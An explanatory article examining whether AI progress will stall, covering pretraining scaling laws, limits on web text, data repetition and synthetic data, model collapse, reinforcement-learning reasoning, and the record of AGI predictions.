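# Will AI progress stall? The arguments, the evidence, and the record of promises that AGI is near

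## What it would mean for AI progress to stall

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the 2020s are large language models, which learn patterns from enormous collections of text and can then write prose, answer questions, produce computer code and operate other software. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading ones, known as frontier models. Their spending on training has risen steeply, and their models have become much more capable. Researchers, investors and governments disagree about how long this can continue. A stall is a lasting slowdown in the best systems' capability gains, and a plateau is the extreme case, in which gains nearly stop.

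People who argue about whether AI progress will stall usually also argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. Developers have said several times that AGI is close, and sceptics reply that it is always supposed to be close. The two disputes are easily run together. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, for example, called the pursuit of AGI unrealistic and said in the same sentence that the "bigger is better" approach was bound to hit a limit (*Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, late 2024). She may be right about both, but the two claims need separate evidence, because a method could reach its limit after producing AGI or keep improving for decades without producing it.

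### How developers make and use a frontier model

Developers train a frontier model in stages, and the finished model uses additional computation to answer each question. The stages depend on different resources, so gains from one can shrink while another still improves models.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect text from across the internet, clean it, and feed it to a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) arranged in layers. The network predicts the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Over a vast number of predictions, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal about how arguments and programs are structured, because all of these help it predict the next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),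 the work of more than 100 independent experts, a pretraining run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The error in a model's predictions falls in a regular pattern as the model, its data and the computation grow. Researchers call the formulas they fit to this pattern scaling laws. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) stress in the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* that these laws describe trends in past data and do not guarantee useful gains from further growth.

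A pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, in large part by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person or computer scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring ones more likely. If a model solves an algebra problem in nine of 64 attempts, for example, training makes those nine more likely. People can score answers by rating them. In mathematics and programming, a computer can compare the result with a known answer or run the code against tests. Automatic checking makes this training easier to repeat, but favours tasks whose answers a machine can check.

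A trained model also uses computation each time it answers, which developers call inference compute. A "reasoning" model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it can try an approach and drop it along the way. More inference compute can therefore improve a model's answers without changing its parameters. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to make good use of the longer chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025 to these later stages, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models, more data and more computation in pretraining.

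### Four claims behind "AI has hit a wall"

In the strongest sense, a stall would mean that AI stops improving. Hobbs and colleagues describe a scenario in which the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They compare it with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Flat test scores are poor evidence for such a stall, because scores on a saturated test level off even if the models keep improving. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel, Soni and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) and found nearly half of them saturated, which makes it hard to tell models apart by their scores.

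Others use "stall" to mean only that gains slow down. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which researchers discovered quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and more rarely once they had used up the easy finds. In November 2024, Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* summarized a series of press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were seeing diminishing returns as they scaled up their next models. This was evidence of a slowdown in one way of improving models, but it did not show that gains would stop. Slower progress can still lead to AGI, though it would take longer.

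A third group expects gains to continue but thinks that the current way of training language models will never produce AGI, because the models lack some ability that more of the same training will not supply. The OECD scenario in which progress continues is similar. In it, systems in 2030 perform digital tasks that would take a person a month but remain weak at learning from experience. AGI appears in the OECD paper only as a variant of the scenario in which progress accelerates.

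Evidence that fits this view comes from the November 2026 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to a second-hand summary, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness in judgment may or may not last, but it does not indicate a slowdown, because the same update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

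Finally, capability may grow while its economic effects lag. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that a Stanford-based expert study, published every five years, concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". The same study calls the pace of development over the past five years unprecedented, as Smith (2026) notes in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. Both can be true because firms take time to reorganise around a new tool, and a product can lose money while it improves. EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025) conflates capability with economic effects when it asks whether AI might fail to displace tens of millions of jobs and so turn out to be a "plateau technology", since the survival of those jobs would be weak evidence about how fast models improve.

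Strictly speaking, AI progress stalls only if gains stop or slow. Someone who holds either of the other two views can accept all the gains that developers report.

### Inputs, scores and useful work

Claims about the speed of AI progress also depend on what the speaker is measuring. It could be inputs such as money, computation and data, scores on benchmarks, which are fixed tests, or the useful work people get done with the systems, which is by far the hardest to measure. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) roughly covers all three. US investment in AI reached about $286 billion in 2025. Scores on OSWorld, a test in which a model operates a computer, rose from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, compared with 72.35% for people. Generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, but adoption is only a proxy for useful work because it measures how many people use the systems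 and not how much they gain.

Any of these can slow while the others continue. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose computing budget stayed flat for eight months would still train as if it had doubled. Gains can also slow while inputs keep growing. Under a typical scaling law, each equal proportional cut in error requires multiplying the input, so a developer who adds the same amount of computation each year will see smaller and smaller gains.

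Benchmark scores can also improve faster than AI's usefulness at real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for systems doing well in controlled tests and worse under real conditions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from figures released by OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI completes inside those companies are far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October 2026. This is one commentator's interpretation, and it makes little use of data from Anthropic, which has not published figures in the same detail.

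AI could also keep doing more useful work after benchmark scores level off. In the OECD's stall scenario, businesses continue to adopt existing systems. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* treats how fast capabilities improve and how widely AI is adopted as separate uncertainties.

Two measures come up constantly in arguments about the pace of capability. One is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It expresses a model's capability as a length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages their successful times to get each task's length. It runs the model on each task six times, then fits a curve that relates the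 chance of success to the length of the task. In a simple form the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a four-hour task, 80% on a one-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is then one hour.

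A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone. The model is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. The person used for comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. A series of a thousand one-hour problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Success rates also differ among tasks near the horizon. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of such tasks, failed every time on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks in that suite come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

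The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch uses the results to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time. This lets it compare models that took different tests, and the index can remain useful after any one test saturates. A higher score indicates a more capable model, but the points have no meaning outside the scale, so a ten-point gain doesn't measure how much more work the model can do. The index also reflects any bias in its benchmarks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic's internal version (the AECI) covers easily checked tasks and might overstate real improvement.

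### The stall argument, premise by premise

Most arguments that AI will stall share one structure:

1. Past gains came mainly from growing an input, above all the computation and data used in pretraining.
2. That input can no longer grow as fast, or each increase now yields less.
3. Nothing else will make up the difference.
4. Therefore the rate of gain will fall and stay lower.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known defender of an argument along these lines. He wrote in Fortune (2025) that he first made it in March 2022, in an article called "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took the opposing view in November 2024, saying "There is no wall."

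Hobbs and colleagues credit larger models, more training computation and more data with most of the progress in generative AI from 2012 to 2023. They add reasoning training and inference compute as drivers in 2024 and 2025. So premise 1 describes the years up to 2023 well, but the years since less well.

Premise 2 combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is about whether the input can keep growing, which depends on the remaining stock of text and on chips, electricity and investors' money. The OECD paper cites an estimate that training computation could keep growing at its current pace until around 2030, when power supply would probably begin to limit it. The second is about whether each increase yields less, which has to be judged from the results of larger pretraining runs.

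Developers could also hold back the input on purpose. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that leading companies agree to cap how accurately their models predict the next token until safety monitoring catches up. Progress would really slow under such an agreement, but the slowdown would be little evidence about the limits of the method.

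Premise 3 matters most to the argument. The Stanford panel finds that scaling is running into limits of data and computation, which is close to premise 2, but it also observes that the frontier has shifted to reasoning and inference compute. Pachocki concedes that reasoning techniques can raise ability without any change on his own yardstick. The argument therefore depends more on how far reinforcement learning can grow, and whether its gains spread beyond mathematics and code, than on the state of pretraining alone. Hobbs and colleagues judge that gains from reasoning training appear to spread less widely than gains from pretraining, so a substitute could work in some fields and fail in others.

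AI systems that help build their successors are another possible substitute. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae, METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. If that is right, premise 3 is false for now, at least at one company. But METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Outsiders cannot check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

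Tests of abilities that language models supposedly lack mainly help answer whether this method can reach AGI, which is a different question from whether progress will stall. A model could fail such a test for years without any of the premises being true.

### The "always around the corner" argument

The case against believing the developers runs as follows:

1. Developers have repeatedly promised AGI by a near date or with a coming model.
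2. AGI did not arrive as promised.
3. The present promise is no better founded than the earlier ones.
4. Therefore the present promise deserves little belief.

People who make this argument often leave premise 3 unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. A forecaster who has been wrong five times may have learned from those errors, or may now have measurements that did not exist before.

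Dated predictions of AGI, read with each speaker's definition of the term, are relevant to premises 1 and 2. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if you "just eyeball" the rate of improvement, "it does make you think that we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". This was a hedged extrapolation, weaker than a promise, and its later date had not yet passed in November 2026, so it would be premature to count it as a broken promise. Developers' statements to customers and investors about particular models are a better test of whether they promised AGI.

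A receding date, one that moves later as time passes so that the event stays about as far off, would support premise 3. So would signs that forecasts follow a company's need to raise money more closely than they follow its results. Forecasts that rest on a measured trend, and that forecasters revise when the trend changes, would count against it.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is only about how far to trust an announcement. It removes one reason to expect AGI soon but doesn't change the measured rate of progress, so someone who wants to show that AI is stalling still has to make the other argument.

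## Pretraining: diminishing returns and a limited supply of text

One half of premise 2 needs no argument. Each increase in pretraining has always improved models less than the one before, and researchers measured this and published a formula for it in 2020. Developers built much larger models anyway. The newer worry concerns the other half, that the input may stop growing, because pretraining needs text as well as chips and the supply of human-written text is limited.

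### How loss falls as computation grows

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a test text, then averaging the results. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.81 means about 16%.

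Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that if a developer divides a computing budget well between model size and data, loss follows a power law:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the computation. Using ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from this pattern at the largest scales they tested, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

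Text looked plentiful on their figures, because they advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on bigger models. A hundredfold increase in computation called for only about 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so the same hundredfold increase calls for ten times as much text. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier study's fixed training schedule, which had made training on less data look worse than it was. To test their result, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same computing budget as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on almost every task.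 Much of the later concern about running out of text stems from this result.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that separates the effects of model size and data:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The A term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the B term is the loss added by limited training data. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

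Suppose a developer has a hundred times the compute used to train Chinchilla. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the developer could use ten times the parameters and ten times the text, or a hundred times the parameters and no new text. The last column of the table uses corrected constants, explained below.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 refit |
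|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Hundred times the parameters, same text | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.87 | 1.91 |

With the 2022 constants, a developer who cannot find more text gets only a little over half of the improvement for the same money. Adding still more parameters hardly helps. Even an infinitely large model trained on that amount of text would have a loss of 1.85, which is worse than the smaller model achieves with ten times as much text.

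The size of this penalty is less certain than the formula suggests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from the colours in one of the original charts. The published constants did not match the points well, partly because of rounding and partly because the original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. With the refitted constants, the developer without new text keeps about three-quarters of the improvement, so a shortage of text still does harm, but less than the original constants implied. The refit supports the original practical advice, since it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla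 Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also upheld that advice.

Small changes in loss can matter a good deal in practice. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of under 3%. Yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. A flattening loss curve is therefore weak evidence on its own that models are getting less useful per dollar.

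### When public text runs out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate of the supply of text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), and later updated it with data from 2024. They put the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Developers throw away most web text, and the researchers judged that 10% to 40% of it is usable once duplicates are removed. But developers can also train on the same text more than once. After adjusting for both, they estimated an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

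The largest known training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by about 2.4 times a year. At that rate they would grow fortyfold in a little over four years. The full model, which also allows for limits on computing power, gives a median date of 2028 for using up the stock of text, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date would come about a year earlier if developers "overtrain", meaning that they train a smaller model on more text than is optimal because smaller models are cheaper to run.

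Forecasts of when training text will run out have also moved later. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cited an earlier version of the estimate, in which high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The updated version counts carefully filtered web text, which had turned out to train models at least as well as curated collections. Anyone who discounts predictions of AGI because earlier dates passed should be similarly wary of predictions of when data will run out.

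Villalobos and colleagues also looked for other stocks of data but found little that would help, because training datasets that grow 2.4-fold a year would quickly use up any fixed stock. Private messages and closed social platforms might hold a couple of quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy on a huge scale and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. There are not enough existing images and video to prevent the shortage. Ten million people writing full-time for a year would produce about 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

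The 2022 formula suggests, however, that most of the benefit of ordinary web text will come before the text runs out. It puts the data penalty at about 0.03 for 400 trillion tokens, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla, so a developer who reached that point could reduce loss only a little further by adding more text of the same kind. This is a rough indication, because the formula was fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters and this estimate extrapolates far beyond that evidence.

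Villalobos and colleagues themselves expected developers to get round the shortage with methods such as synthetic data and more efficient learning. Researchers can partly measure how long these methods could delay the shortage.

### Repeating text and learning more from it

The cheapest response is to train on the same text again. The Chinchilla formula doesn't cover this case, because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, it assumes that the model sees every token exactly once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, some of them for up to 1,500 passes (epochs) over the same data, and replaced D with an effective amount of data D′:

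D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Each extra pass adds a little less than the one before. With R* = 15, four passes are worth about 3.7 times the unique text and 16 passes about 10.5 times, and the total never exceeds 16 times, however often the text is repeated.

In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion, so repeated text worked nearly as well as new text. Adding computer code to the training data also helped, by up to as much as doubling the text would, even on tests of ordinary language. But the 2028 estimate already allows for as much as a fivefold gain from repetition, so repeating the data cannot postpone that date by much more.

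Repeating text too many times can also make a model worse. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that loss eventually rises again because the model overfits, learning peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. The formula above doesn't allow for this, and most such runs were left out when it was fitted. Kim and colleagues asked what a developer should do with a fixed supply of text and unlimited computation, which is roughly where current trends lead. They cite estimates that computation for pretraining grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%.

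They first tried much stronger weight decay, a standard setting that discourages overfitting by pulling a model's parameters towards zero. The best value was 30 times the usual one, and with it larger models kept improving. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. From a fitted curve, they estimated that averaging an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would reach a loss of 3.34 (3.27 with better settings), compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. They also estimated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of methods. A developer doesn't have to run all those models afterwards, because one small model trained to imitate eight kept 83% of the benefit of averaging them.

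These experiments used 200 million tokens, about 1/50,000 of a frontier training set. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from their own scaling laws that the advantage will persist at larger sizes, but nobody outside the frontier companies can easily check that. If it fully persisted, it would be worth about two years of growth at 2.4 times a year. That would postpone the problem meaningfully, but to keep pace indefinitely, researchers would have to find another such improvement every two years.

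### Synthetic text and model collapse

Developers can also have a model write training text. A common method is to have it rewrite real documents in a different form, then train a new model on both the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites contain few new facts, but a model seems to learn the content more thoroughly from several versions of a document than from several identical copies.

The 2026 results on synthetic text are fairly encouraging. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that simple rephrasing worked as well as having 1.48 times as much real text, and that two more elaborate variants raised this to 1.64 and 1.80 times. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) claims that adapting the synthetic text to the model being trained gives 5.2 times as much effective data as plain repetition. The two papers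 use different baselines, so their figures can't be compared directly.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) shows that small experiments can predict what share of a large training set should be rewritten text. When real text was the limit, the predicted share gave a loss within 1.14% of the best observed. The best share rises with scale and differs between mathematics, code, question-answering and general web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) finds that the wording of the instruction given to the model that writes the text matters most, and that this model doesn't always need more than 10 billion parameters.

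In some of these experiments, part of the gain may be knowledge from a larger model. In the megadocs study, a model with 300 million parameters learned from 200 million real tokens plus rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is far larger and had trained on vastly more text. A frontier developer has no larger, better-trained model to write its synthetic data. Synthetic data has a stronger record where a computer can check the output, as in mathematics, programming and games, because the check adds information the model did not have. Villalobos and colleagues thought it much less clear whether the benefit would extend to ordinary language.

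The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when each generation of a model trains on text from the generation before. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events disappear and the model's behaviour narrows. This happens because any finite sample of a model's output will miss some unusual material, so the next model is not trained on it and cannot pass it on. After enough generations, the output becomes useless.

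Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most studies of model collapse throw away the old data at every generation. Real developers have no reason to do that. The team trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. In one version of the experiment, each model's output replaced the previous training set. In the other, they added it to all the earlier data, including the original stories. The loss rose with each generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

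They also showed why in a simplified mathematical model, where each generation fits a straight-line relationship to the data. If new data replaces old, every generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the error added by generation i shrinks roughly as 1/i², because the new synthetic data is a smaller and smaller share of all the data. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations there are.

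This is a good answer to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but the experiments used models of at most 125 million parameters, and the result was less clean for images, where error still rose slowly and details such as glasses tended to disappear. A limit on the error is also a fairly weak standard. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts it as collapse if a model does significantly worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data, which could easily happen even if the error stayed within a limit. This stricter test is more useful for the stall argument, where the question is whether synthetic text can replace human text that developers no longer have.

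Some theoretical work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving further as its training set grows. By any plausible estimate, the web passed that level some time ago. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed pages contain some AI-generated or AI-modified text, although "AI-modified" could include a lot of light editing. Frontier models kept improving over the same period, which is hard to reconcile with a strict 0.1% limit, even if later training stages may have hidden some damage. The sensible reading of the literature seems to be the one in *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026): adding synthetic data carelessly can cause collapse, while careful selection can reduce the harm or even improve the model.

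### Orion, GPT-4.5 and the AI100 finding

Press reports of diminishing returns appeared in November 2024. One was that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was improving on its predecessor by less than the company had hoped. Altman denied that month that there was a wall. In December Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, told a research conference that pretraining in its existing form would end. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* quotes him as saying, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which Altman had said beforehand would be the company's last model without built-in step-by-step reasoning.

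OpenAI published neither the size of GPT-4.5 nor its loss, so outsiders can't tell whether the model fell short of the scaling law or matched it, and the evidence doesn't establish that scaling stopped working. Even a model that matched the law could have disappointed people. Under the 2022 formula, using ten times Chinchilla's computation, with the increase split evenly between parameters and text, lowers the loss from 1.94 to about 1.86. Anyone who expected a leap from that expected more than the formula predicted. Altman and the people who spoke of a wall could both have been right, since the loss can keep falling as predicted while further scaling is still a poor way to spend the next billion dollars.

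In November 2026, the Stanford AI100 panel took a position closer to the sceptics'. Its twelve experts, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years. According to Constantin, the limits they now see are a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of computation for frontier models, and they expect better algorithms, smaller models and reasoning to matter more. The panel did not conclude that progress as a whole will stall. According to Smith's summary, it said that if the current pace holds, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

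This is an expert judgement, not a measurement, and developers have published little that would settle it. The clearest contrary evidence comes from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal information that same month and found no clear data bottleneck. Both could be right if the shortage is of ordinary web text and a company like Anthropic now gets much of its improvement from other kinds of data.

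### Do small gains compound over long tasks?

The main reply is that returns on loss and on short tests are diminishing, but that this doesn't matter much. People want AI systems to carry out long tasks, and a small gain in accuracy on each step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

The argument rests on a short formula. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that its errors are independent of one another, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. The number of steps H that the model can complete with probability s is:

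H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, a model that is 99% accurate on each step can manage 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can manage 693. On a benchmark of single questions the improvement would be less than one percentage point, but the model can handle tasks ten times as long.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks that AI needs a different architecture, has used the same formula since 2023 to argue that language models are unsuited to long outputs. He argues that with any fixed error rate, a long enough output will almost certainly contain a mistake. At 99% accuracy, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is about 1 in 23,000. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from the same assumptions but reach the opposite conclusion, because the error rate isn't fixed. Raising accuracy to 99.9% increases the chance of completing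 those 1,000 steps without a mistake to 37%.

For small error rates, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model must cut its error rate to a tenth to do tasks ten times as long. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, for example, means removing nine out of every ten errors. Whether compounding offsets pretraining's diminishing returns therefore depends on how quickly pretraining reduces errors.

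A rough calculation suggests that most of the growth in time horizons came from something other than lower pretraining loss. The calculation assumes that errors per step fall in proportion to the part of the loss above the floor E. Nobody has established this, so the result gives only a sense of scale. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in computation cut that part of the loss from about 0.25 to 0.12, which would double the length of task a model can complete. At fourfold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that time horizons were doubling every seven months, which comes to about a fiftyfold increase over the same period.

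Sinha and colleagues found that the assumption of independent errors also fails. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any error comes from failing to carry out known steps. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But the best of them in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns, because its accuracy on each turn dropped as the task went on.

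To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they filled it with correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level, which suggests that long inputs alone reduce accuracy. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell much further. Errors make further errors more likely, so the simple formula is too optimistic for these models and, if anything, LeCun understated the problem. Larger models lasted for more turns, with no sign of diminishing returns over the few sizes available, but size alone did not remove this sensitivity to earlier mistakes.

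The formula can also be too pessimistic. It treats every error as final, but a model that checks its work can notice and correct a mistake. It also treats all steps as equally hard. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on most of METR's tasks near its time horizon suggest that many failures come from particular things a model can't do rather than from random errors. Raising average accuracy won't help a model complete longer tasks much if they include a step it still can't do.

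Reasoning made by far the biggest difference in these experiments. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, earlier mistakes did not make later ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, failed at as few as four steps if it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,100. DeepSeek achieved its gain by training its existing model to reason at length, without a larger pretraining run.

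## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as a second way to scale

Premise 3 of the stall argument is that nothing will make up for slower gains from pretraining. Since late 2024, the main candidate for doing so has been reinforcement learning, together with the longer reasoning it makes possible. Both have produced large gains, so the dispute is about how much further developers can push them and how much that will cost.

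### How a model learns to reason from checked answers

Take a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes, say, 16 separate solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program called a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The most common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scores each solution against the rest of its group:

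advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in right solutions slightly more probable and those in wrong ones slightly less. The updated model attempts the next batch of problems.

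The verifier checks only the final answer, and nobody shows the model how to reason. A correct answer therefore earns the same reward whether the model reached it directly or noticed a dead end and started again. On hard problems, solutions that include such checking are right more often, so training makes them more common and the reasoning gets longer. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the best-known case, the "aha moment" at which DeepSeek-R1 began to reconsider its own work during training. This behaviour may not have been new, since several later studies found similar behaviour in models before any reinforcement learning.

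The model learns nothing from a problem if its 16 solutions are all wrong or all right, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, and these are hardest to find in fields with little training data.

### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and the appeal of a cheap new input

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, two months before the press reports of diminishing returns from pretraining. The announcement showed that accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose steadily with the computation used for reinforcement learning and also rose with the computation used for each answer. Neither increase required a larger pretraining run or more text from the web.

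DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. It was the first model with openly released parameters to match o1, and DeepSeek published its method, so other researchers could copy it. The reinforcement learning also took little computation compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero, a version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, used 100,000 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) on reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining computation. At that level, a developer could increase reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it used as much computation as pretraining. This is why many people took o1 and R1 as an answer to the fears about pretraining.

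Developers used up that room quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

### Ord's estimate of the returns

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford took a gloomier view of the o1 charts in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025). A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the compute, rather than 100 times.

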